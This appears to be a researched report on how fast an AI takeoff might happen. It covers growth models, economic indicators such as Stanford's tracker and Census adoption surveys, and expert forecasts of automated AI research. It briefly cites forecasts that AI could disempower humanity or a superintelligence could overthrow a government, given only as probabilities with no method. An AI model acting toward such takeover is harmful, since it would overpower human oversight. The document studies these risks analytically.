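Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks from people in the past, then project that process forward, assuming that automation also speeds up the search for new ideas. If AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, growth rises only from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. Whether machines will eventually do all tasks or some will always need people makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task and fades if they can't.

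In their other projection, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Because growth rises gradually over decades, the projection would almost certainly count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test. It starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual American rate, so the economy is not on that path.

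Jones and Tonetti call their results preliminary, and the historical estimates are shaky. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". They find that machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of task. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that gap would be only 0.1 points.

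*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. But the weak-links model permits very fast growth if automation is fast enough. With σ at 0.3, output doubles whenever machines take over 38 per cent of the tasks that people still do, as long as the freed workers move and the machines can keep up with demand. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, which implies about 2.6 doublings in 73 years, or one every 28 years. Because the formula keeps the number of workers fixed, this rate should be compared with growth in American output per person, which was roughly 2 per cent a year, or a doubling about every 35 years. If AI shrank the remaining human share of tasks by the same proportion in ten years, growth would average about 20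 per cent a year.

Restated in terms of tasks, Christiano's test is therefore that a takeoff is slow if AI takes over 38 per cent of the remaining human tasks within some four-year period before it first does so within a single year. Weak links determine how much AI must automate to double output, but when and how fast that happens depends on how quickly AI can learn those tasks.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes 13 per cent growth in 2040 as Jones's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30 per cent because it expects automation to come sooner. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) sides with Jones, who accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly. Historical averages are a weak guide because they come from machines that engineers designed for one task at a time, whereas a single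 AI model can learn thousands of tasks at once. But the easiest tasks were automated first, and those left may be harder than any automated so far.

### Obstacles outside the software

Physical work is the largest remaining obstacle once AI can do office work. Rewiring an old building takes dexterity that robots lack, and companies need time and materials to build robots in large numbers. These problems would mainly delay growth, because AI engineers could work on the robots and the robots could eventually build more of themselves. Land and some other natural resources could limit output permanently, since nobody can make much more of them. If such a fixed input earns 5 per cent of income, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between it and everything else is 0.5, and everything else becomes unlimited, output can rise at most twentyfold. That allows just over four doublings, more than enough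 for a fast takeoff.

Adoption also takes time, because firms have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and reorganise departments before a new technology pays off. Official statistics miss much of that investment, so measured productivity dips and later rises. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes it. Estimates for the next decade differ widely, even among economists who use similar methods. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his inputs and got 0.7. Neither figure rules out faster growth later. Adoption could also speed up if new companies built around AI took customers from firms that were slow to change.

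Regulation could block growth, because a law can stay in force for as long as voters want it. Opposition to AI is already strong enough to stop some construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But if one country banned AI, others could still grow, and their growth would put pressure on it to lift the ban. A lasting block would probably need agreement among most of the large economies. Rules that only reserve certain decisions for people, such as signing off a prescription, would create permanent weak links. How much these held back growth would depend on how much human work they required.

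People may also prefer humans for some jobs, however good machines become. Jones and Tonetti mention running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport, and sitting with a confused dementia patient through the night. If such tasks made up 5 per cent of the total, machines did the rest without limit, and σ was 0.3, output would rise 3.6-fold with workers staying put, or about 72-fold with everyone moving into the remaining jobs. Growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those jobs, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. A preference for human service can therefore hold growth to that rate in the very long run, but only after output has become several, and perhaps many, times larger.

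It would also affect who gets paid. If AI did almost all the work, its owners could receive most of the economy's income or very little. Suppose human-only tasks account for 5 per cent of spending today, σ is 0.5, and machines make everything else a thousand times more plentiful while the number of people doing the human tasks stays the same. Prices of the plentiful goods would fall so far that about 98 per cent of spending would go to the human tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's long-run projections, the share of income that goes to owners of machines and other capital rises to 100 per cent if machines eventually do everything, falls to zero if some tasks always need people, and stays at a little over a third in the case between.

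## Economic signals that would tell the scenarios apart

If machines took over most work, official statistics on output, investment and income would eventually reflect it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) proposed several tests for a singularity, by which he means growth that keeps accelerating. He concluded from American data that a singularity was not near. He dates its arrival to the year growth passes 20 per cent, about the pace of Christiano's four-year doubling. In an early version of the paper, Nordhaus (2015) hoped that economists would use the tests to keep a "running scoreboard".

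### Nordhaus's tests

The tests come from a model in which labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, produce the economy's output. Labour grows slowly, while information capital improves rapidly. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital makes up a growing share of firms' costs, and its improvement adds more and more to growth. For example, when 40 per cent of income goes to capital, 10 per cent growth in effective capital adds about 4 percentage points to output growth. At 80 per cent, it adds about 8 points. Higher output also pays for more investment, so capital grows faster. If the elasticity is below 1, the share shrinks, and better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth.

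Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, capital that becomes 10 per cent more productive each year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. It passed 20 per cent a year around the time capital's share of income passed 80 per cent.

| What Nordhaus examined | What it should do before a singularity | What he found in the United States |
|---|---|---|
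| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Exceed 1 | About 1, too uncertain to settle the matter |
| Productivity growth | Rise | Well below its mid-century peak |
| Capital's share of income | Rise towards 100% | Rising by about half a percentage point a year |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rise faster and faster | Falling slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rise towards 100% | Rising slowly |
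| Productivity gains that official figures miss | Grow, and show up in industries that use computers | No sign of this |

Only the rising shares of capital and information capital pointed towards a singularity. If capital's share kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century. But this method assumes a constant pace, whereas a takeoff would make the shares rise faster. One commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* thought such economic evidence put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 per cent, but still left a meaningful chance of one soon.

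Some of the tests could also come back negative during a real takeoff. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, capital's share can fall even as output multiplies, and growth can speed up with an elasticity of substitution well below 1 if machines keep taking over tasks. Nordhaus's model leaves out this kind of automation.

### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of AI indicators that included a Takeoff Tracker, since renamed the Transformation Tracker. It follows twelve American data series, three of which come from Nordhaus: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock. The lab dropped his ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. The ratio might rise if companies built a great deal of equipment before it raised output much, but it would probably fall in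 a fully automated economy as each machine produced more and more.

One of the lab's additions is a "network-adjusted" capital share, which measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. If it reached 100 per cent for electronics, machines would be making machines with no paid human work. The tracker also covers output growth, real interest rates, energy use and electricity generation.

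To grade a series, the lab fits a trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates how the series would have fluctuated if the trend had stayed flat at its 2010 level. The lab counts the latest one-year average as strong evidence of transformation if it is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, mild evidence if it is between the 80th and 95th, contradictory evidence if it is at or below the 20th, and neutral otherwise.

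The July 2026 update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), has these readings:

- **Strong evidence:** capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets.
- **Mild evidence:** real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation.
- **Neutral:** growth of output; two measures of productivity growth; total energy use; the network-adjusted capital share, both for electronics and for whichever industry has the highest.

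Real interest rates were still neutral in the version the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published in June. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

If nothing had changed since 2010, chance would put two or three of the twelve series in the mild or strong groups. Six are there, but both strong readings are upward trends that began long before modern AI, and the lab deliberately counts their persistence as evidence. The extra equipment and electricity probably both reflect data-centre construction, so they should not count as two independent signs. Output and productivity growth, the most direct measures of an impact takeoff, have not changed noticeably.

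### Use of AI, productivity and jobs

Figures on firms' use of AI appear much sooner than most economic statistics. The Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks, or 1.2 million over twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). It asks whether they used AI in any part of the business during the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. About 70 per cent of the increase came after early May, so the spread of AI seems to have sped up.

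The long-term trend is hard to follow because the bureau keeps changing the question. Until November 2025 it asked only about the use of AI in producing goods or services. Goldschlag reports that use by that narrower measure rose from 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025. In October 2026 the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with a presidential order. The first two results with the new wording were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent.

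Other measures give very different levels. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but that figure seems to come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers may not be typical. None of these measures distinguishes a firm that uses AI to edit emails from one that has automated its accounts department.

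Rising use of AI has had little visible effect on the economy as a whole. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) found "limited signs of broad-based transformation" in output and employment data, with effects concentrated in parts of the economy. A modest improvement in productivity would be hard to spot. If growth in output per hour typically strays by 1.5 percentage points from its average each year, economists would need about nine years of data to be reasonably confident that the average had risen by one point. By contrast, a jump to 10 per cent growth would stand out within a year.

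Software data show more directly how AI's help turns into finished products. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that, according to Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. If both figures describe the same developers, each one per cent of extra coding produced roughly a quarter of a per cent more releases. Weak links would produce this pattern, since somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

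Employment data point to an effect on young workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 25,000 firms that used the payroll company ADP for the five years to April 2026. These firms employed 4.6 million workers with a recorded occupation in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The report ranks more than 730 occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8 per cent a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and risen by 2.0 per cent a year in the least exposed fifth. Compounded, the gap is about 18 per cent. An August update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put a similar gap at 19 per cent.

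Employment among workers of all ages grew in both groups, by 1.1 and 2.0 per cent a year. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 per cent of the sample, so if they were spread across occupations like everyone else, the 18 per cent gap would amount to about half a per cent of all jobs.

It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler attribute a fall in junior hiring to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their result holds after accounting for remote work and interest rates. The Budget Lab at Yale, which uses a national household survey instead of payroll records, finds little relationship between exposure to AI and overall employment. The ADP sample also leaves out firms founded during the five years, so it would miss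 young people who found work at start-ups.

### Which signals help to tell the scenarios apart

A signal is useful only if it is more likely in one scenario than in another. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a fast takeoff, so 20 out of 100 equally likely futures have one. A signal appears in 60 per cent of the futures with a fast takeoff and in 30 per cent of the others, which is 12 of the 20 and 24 of the other 80. An observer who sees it should raise the probability to 12 in 36, or 33 per cent. If the signal does not appear, the probability falls to 8 in 64, or 12.5 per cent.

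Once a signal has appeared, all that matters is how many times more likely it was before a fast takeoff than otherwise. If it was twice as likely, an observer who put the chance of a fast takeoff at 20 per cent should raise it to 33 per cent, whether the signal's probabilities in the two cases were 60 and 30 per cent or 10 and 5 per cent. A signal that is equally likely in both cases should not change the estimate, however dramatic it looks.

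By this standard, AI companies' fast revenue growth and heavy investment do little to distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one, since both would probably begin that way. Ordinary technology booms have the same features. The share of firms using AI is also weak evidence. Most successful technologies spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the last firms adopt them, so a faster rise in 2026 would be expected of any useful product. The fall in young people's employment could come from AI that replaces junior staff and then improves no further.

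Broad productivity growth is more informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer gives a fast takeoff a 20 per cent chance, a slow one 30 per cent and no takeoff 50 per cent. Productivity growth then rises across most industries for five years, but world output does not double in any single year. The observer thinks this had a 10 per cent chance of happening before a fast takeoff, an 80 per cent chance in a slow one and a 10 per cent chance without any takeoff. The updated chances are about 6 per cent for a fast takeoff, 77 per cent for a slow one and 16 per cent for none. The chance of any takeoff has risen from 50 to 84 per cent, but a fast one has become much less likely. People who disagree about takeoff will choose different inputs. But if broad gains accumulate for many years beforehand, the takeoff will probably count as slow under Christiano's test.

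Signals that share a cause are weaker evidence together than they seem. Data centres drive chip purchases, electricity use and construction, so an observer who doubled the odds of a scenario for each of these would be counting the same data centres three times.

### When quiet statistics mean little

A fast takeoff might give no economic warning. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, as in the earlier example, AI still accounts for only about 1 per cent of world output a year before the first one-year doubling begins. Nordhaus's tests would show almost nothing up to that point, and official figures for the following year might not come out until the doubling was well under way.

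Calm statistics are therefore only weak evidence against a future fast takeoff. If the statistics give a clear signal before only 10 per cent of fast takeoffs, and a false one 5 per cent of the time when no fast takeoff is coming, then seeing no signal lowers a 20 per cent estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff to about 19 per cent. The neutral readings for output and productivity are good evidence that an impact takeoff had not started by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about whether one will start in 2028.

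However, AI that could automate research should be useful elsewhere first. Banks, drug companies and engineering firms also pay for the programming, statistics, writing and planning that research requires, and AI companies need customers to help pay for chips. If that is right, years of visible gains should usually come before a fast takeoff, which makes their absence stronger evidence against one. If productivity would rise noticeably before half of all fast takeoffs but in only a tenth of other futures, seeing no rise would lower a 20 per cent estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff to about 12 per cent.

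The spread of AI through firms supports the first part of this argument, as customers find today's systems useful. It is less certain that productivity must rise before research is automated. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research at once, while a bank may spend a year checking that the model is safe and retraining staff. AI may also improve fastest at work that a computer can check, which includes much of AI research but only a small part of the economy. The argument is therefore stronger against a fast takeoff that builds up over a decade than against one that takes two years. Gains should appear in programming and engineering sooner than in the whole economy, so those fields are probably a better place to look.

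| Signal | Expected before a fast takeoff | Expected in a slow takeoff | Latest reading | Approximate reporting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US firms using AI | Rises, but may still be far from complete | Rises until nearly all firms use it | 25.0%, two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Two to three weeks |
| US productivity growth | Little change until takeoff is under way | Rises across industries for several years | No break from recent levels, July 2026 | One to two months for output per hour, then revisions |
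| Coding activity and software releases | Coding soars and releases lag behind | Releases catch up as firms reorganise | Up by as much as 180% and by 30%, September 2026 report | Irregular; depends on new studies |
| Jobs of workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations | May fall, with little change for older workers | Losses spread gradually to other ages and occupations | Down 3.8% a year, November 2022 to April 2026 | About two months |
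| Capital's share of US income | Stays near its old trend | Rises faster than its old trend, unless human-only work takes most spending | Old upward trend continues, July 2026 | Two to three months |
| Network-adjusted capital share in electronics | Flat until machines can largely build machines | Climbs towards 100% over many years | Flat or slightly falling, July 2026 | Probably a year or more |
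| Growth of US electricity generation | Rises as companies build data centres | Rises for years as factories and robots add to demand | Slight uptick, July 2026 | About two months |

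## What forecasters expect

Official statistics are a weak guide to the next few years, so estimates of takeoff come mostly from people who model AI progress, surveys, and individuals who state their own odds. Some forecasters expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, while the typical expert on one large panel gives a one in five chance that AGI will not arrive this century.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

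Davidson estimated how long it will take to get from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He extended Bio Anchors, an earlier model of when developers would have enough computing power to train AGI. Bio Anchors has three parts: the computation needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that amount, and the rate at which the largest training runs grow.

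Davidson's median guess is that AGI would take 10^36 FLOP (arithmetic operations) with 2020 algorithms. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest models of 2022 at about 10^24 FLOP, a trillion times less.

Bio Anchors assumed that algorithms and chips improve at steady rates. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson replaces this assumption with two feedback loops. In the first, investors spend more as AI becomes more impressive, which pays for larger training runs and more research. In the second, AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms. At each step, the model uses the largest training run to estimate what share of tasks AI can do, adds AI's work to that of human researchers, and calculates how much chips and algorithms improve as a result. Those improvements make the next training run more effective.

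Davidson guesses that AI will have automated 20 to 40 per cent of AI research tasks by the time it could do 20 per cent of tasks in the wider economy. That would make AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The effect then grows, and in his simulations it shortens takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

Once AI can do all the research, researchers are no longer scarce. Davidson estimates that doubling the efficiency of AI software took about 40,000 researcher-years in the early 2020s (20,000 people for two years). If a doubling takes a hundred times as much work by the time AGI arrives, it will require 4 million researcher-years. A company that trained AGI with 10^32 FLOP over four months could run 100 million copies on a tenth of the chips it used for training. Those copies would do 4 million years of research in about two weeks if they never duplicated one another's work, though Davidson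 allows about a month.

Astral Codex Ten tried the model's online version and found that most changes to the assumptions move the date of AGI but don't prevent an explosion. There is no explosion if extra researchers add very little, or if the tasks AI can't do hold everything else back.

Davidson gives the probabilities below on the condition that AGI arrives by 2100. He warns that they are "not robust".

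| Takeoff shorter than | AGI needs about 10^36 FLOP | AGI needs about 10^31 FLOP | 10^36 FLOP, counting only tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Takeoff looks slower in the last column because it is measured from an earlier point, when AI can do a fifth of AI research but not yet a fifth of the economy's cognitive work. It is faster in the middle column partly because AGI is closer to existing AI. The models of 2022 were only seven orders of magnitude below 10^31, and AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks has to come somewhere in between. Companies could also still raise their spending quickly, for example by using a larger share of the world's chips for training, whereas they might have exhausted that option before reaching 10^36.

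The middle column is probably the better guide for anyone expecting AGI soon. Davidson expected effective compute to grow roughly tenfold a year at first, which would take it from 10^24 in 2022 to 10^31 in about 2029. A forecaster who expects AGI before 2030 is therefore assuming that it requires somewhere near 10^31. On Davidson's numbers, that forecaster should put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 40 per cent.

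The takeoff Davidson describes may also be close to starting. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI has made research there perhaps 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast, near the top of the range he expected at the 20 per cent mark, where that takeoff begins. But the figures cover only one company, and AI companies' sales are a tiny fraction of the $10 trillion a year that he thinks AI at that mark could add to output.

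Davidson expects the impact takeoff to be slower. If AI does what people want, he thinks it will take about ten years to go from doing 20 per cent of economic tasks to doing more than 95 per cent, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers resist and people hesitate to hand over decisions. His model allows output to rise fourfold from cognitive labour alone. Over ten years, that would be growth of about 15 per cent a year, not quite enough to double output in four years. Investment and new technology would add to that growth. He also gives a 15 per cent chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to output when it first becomes able to disempower humanity.

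### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo, who argued against using output to measure takeoff, leads the AI Futures Project. The group published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 and now maintains a forecasting model with three main milestones:

- An **automated coder** exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
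- **Top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model first used METR's time horizons to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, which required guessing how long a horizon would be enough. In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut his guess for the 80 per cent horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

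*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways to estimate the date. The team prefers the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an uplift of 20 marks an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If current uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, the date would be spring 2029. If current uplift were 2 but the doubling time were three and a half months, which the team derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be late 2027.

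The other marker is revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds that the leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The team extrapolates from that relationship to guess how much the company will be earning when it first has an automated coder. They estimate that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year and expect that growth to slow. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also rises when a company devotes more chips to serving customers or charges them more. Investors value AI companies largely on revenue, so a high share price and a forecast based on revenue partly reflect the same sales figures.

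Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs to all three, and the authors admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

The team also compares events with *AI 2027*. If the world moves at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, an event the scenario places 18 months after publication happens after 24 months. The team put the pace at about 65 per cent in April 2026 and 70 to 90 per cent in August. At 75 per cent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the team's own estimate, uplift was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. A commenter replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figure.

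Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The scenario's authors did not think events would usually move so fast, so they are not badly wrong if events run somewhat behind it.

### The November revision

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50 per cent. The group's estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 now range from 35 to 65 per cent.

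They read METR's report as showing that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by November. The team tried several ways of estimating what would follow from it:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
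| Extend the productivity gains that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

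These methods are far from independent, since most rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it. The last row also depends on the least typical simulations. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 40 of 1,000 simulated futures reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November, and in those nearly everything happens quickly. The predicted dates moved later when the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth than those simulations usually show.

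The estimate of 1.7 may also be too high, since METR gave a wide range for the speed-up at Anthropic. Suppose an observer starts with a 4 per cent chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7. Suppose also that METR would report such a figure 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent if it were not. After reading the report, the observer should raise that chance to 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.096), or 25 per cent. That is a large increase, but it leaves the figure far from settled. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much" because of Anthropic's redactions.

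In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that forecasters should have changed their minds earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Surveys and crowds

Broader groups expect much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means AI better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050. Superforecasters,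 people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

Someone who held both median expert views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent, but the panel's own median could be different. For example, three panellists might put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 60, 80 and 100 per cent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes by 2100, at 50, 20 and 90 per cent respectively. The median answers are 80 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 40 per cent. But the panellists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 30, 16 and 90 per cent, with a median of 30 per cent.

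In the largest survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts questioned 2,778 of them in late 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, gives the results. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, compared with 2164 the year before.

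Those two dates are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's respondents estimated when machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them that way. Much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the survey's wording, so it should not be read as a prediction of a very slow impact takeoff.

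AI Impacts asked about an intelligence explosion more directly in its 2022 survey. It gave respondents the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was "about an even chance" that this was broadly correct. These researchers expected AGI decades later than the AI Futures Project does, but many thought the change could be abrupt when it came.

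In July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second. The first requires a system to pass several set tests, and the second also requires it to assemble a complicated model car. The medians are about four years apart, but this is not the crowd's median estimate of the gap, for the same reason that the FRI panel's medians do not multiply exactly. Passing either set of tests would not mean that AI could do most of the economy's work.

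### Individual forecasters

Christiano is one of the few people to have estimated the probability of a fast takeoff as defined by the output test. He put it at about 30 per cent when he proposed the test in 2018. A later online comment, apparently also by him, raises this to between 40 and 50 per cent, with nearly all of that probability on outcomes close to the dividing line, where AI's output roughly triples each year. According to the comment, the answer depends largely on how much revenue AI generates before it transforms the economy. A slow takeoff would be very likely if that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, but if it were only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend on how one valued investment in AI itself. Anthropic's third-quarter sales, equivalent to $67 billion a year, are still in the lower range.

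Short timelines make a slow takeoff much harder. If world output first doubles within a year in 2029, a slow takeoff would require it to have doubled over the four years from 2025 to 2028, or over an earlier four-year period. With growth of 3.5 per cent in 2025 and 3.1 per cent in 2026, doubling by the end of 2028 would take growth of about 37 per cent a year in both 2027 and 2028. Anyone who expects output to double within a year before 2030 is therefore in effect predicting a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. A slow takeoff remains possible if superintelligence arrives in 2027 but takes years to change the economy.

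*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes Christiano's view that, if nobody slows development, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. In lectures the same month, Christiano said that AI research might soon speed up as mathematics already had (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his claim that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He concedes that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but thinks the money going into automating it may make up for that.

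Yudkowsky expects a more sudden takeoff than Christiano usually does. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes the view that the jump to strongly superhuman AI might take only a few hours. A jump that fast would leave little reason to wait for clearer signs of danger before working on the technical problem of controlling AI.

In November 2026 Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the earlier analysis of explosive growth, gave a roughly 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both thought the difference mattered little for policy, because even a one in five chance calls for a serious plan.

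In September 2026, more than 20 researchers wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The group included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported on their paper.

### Why the numbers diverge

The FRI panel's answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, while the AI Futures team gives 35 to 65 per cent before 2028. Definitions don't explain the difference, because the AI Futures team requires AI to match the very best experts, which is, if anything, harder than the panel's standard of beating nine professionals out of ten.

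The forecasts differ partly because they attach different conditions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what will happen if AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible". Before then, some of its authors had assumed this and others had not. The FRI question has no such condition, so its panellists should allow for regulation, wars and voluntary pauses. A reader who accepts a 50 per cent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 without a slowdown, but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a pause long enough to rule it out, should put the overall chance at 30 per cent. Such an adjustment is reasonable, since OpenAI paused some training twice in 2026.

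The timing of FRI's survey probably matters too. FRI asked its questions before METR's report and most of the year's strongest models came out. Some experts might give earlier dates now, though moving the median from 2050 to 2027 would take an enormous change.

The people asked also differ. The forecasters with the shortest timelines belong to a small group who read and often defer to one another. Mother Jones notes that Christiano is married to Cotra, the METR researcher who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its research speed threshold. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for uplift partly because he respects the judgement of Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Agreement within this group is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, but its members also follow AI research more closely than most people who answer large surveys. Even so, Sarma and colleagues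 find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. Sarma and colleagues report that asking for the same date in different ways can move researchers' answers by 10 to 15 years.

### Track records

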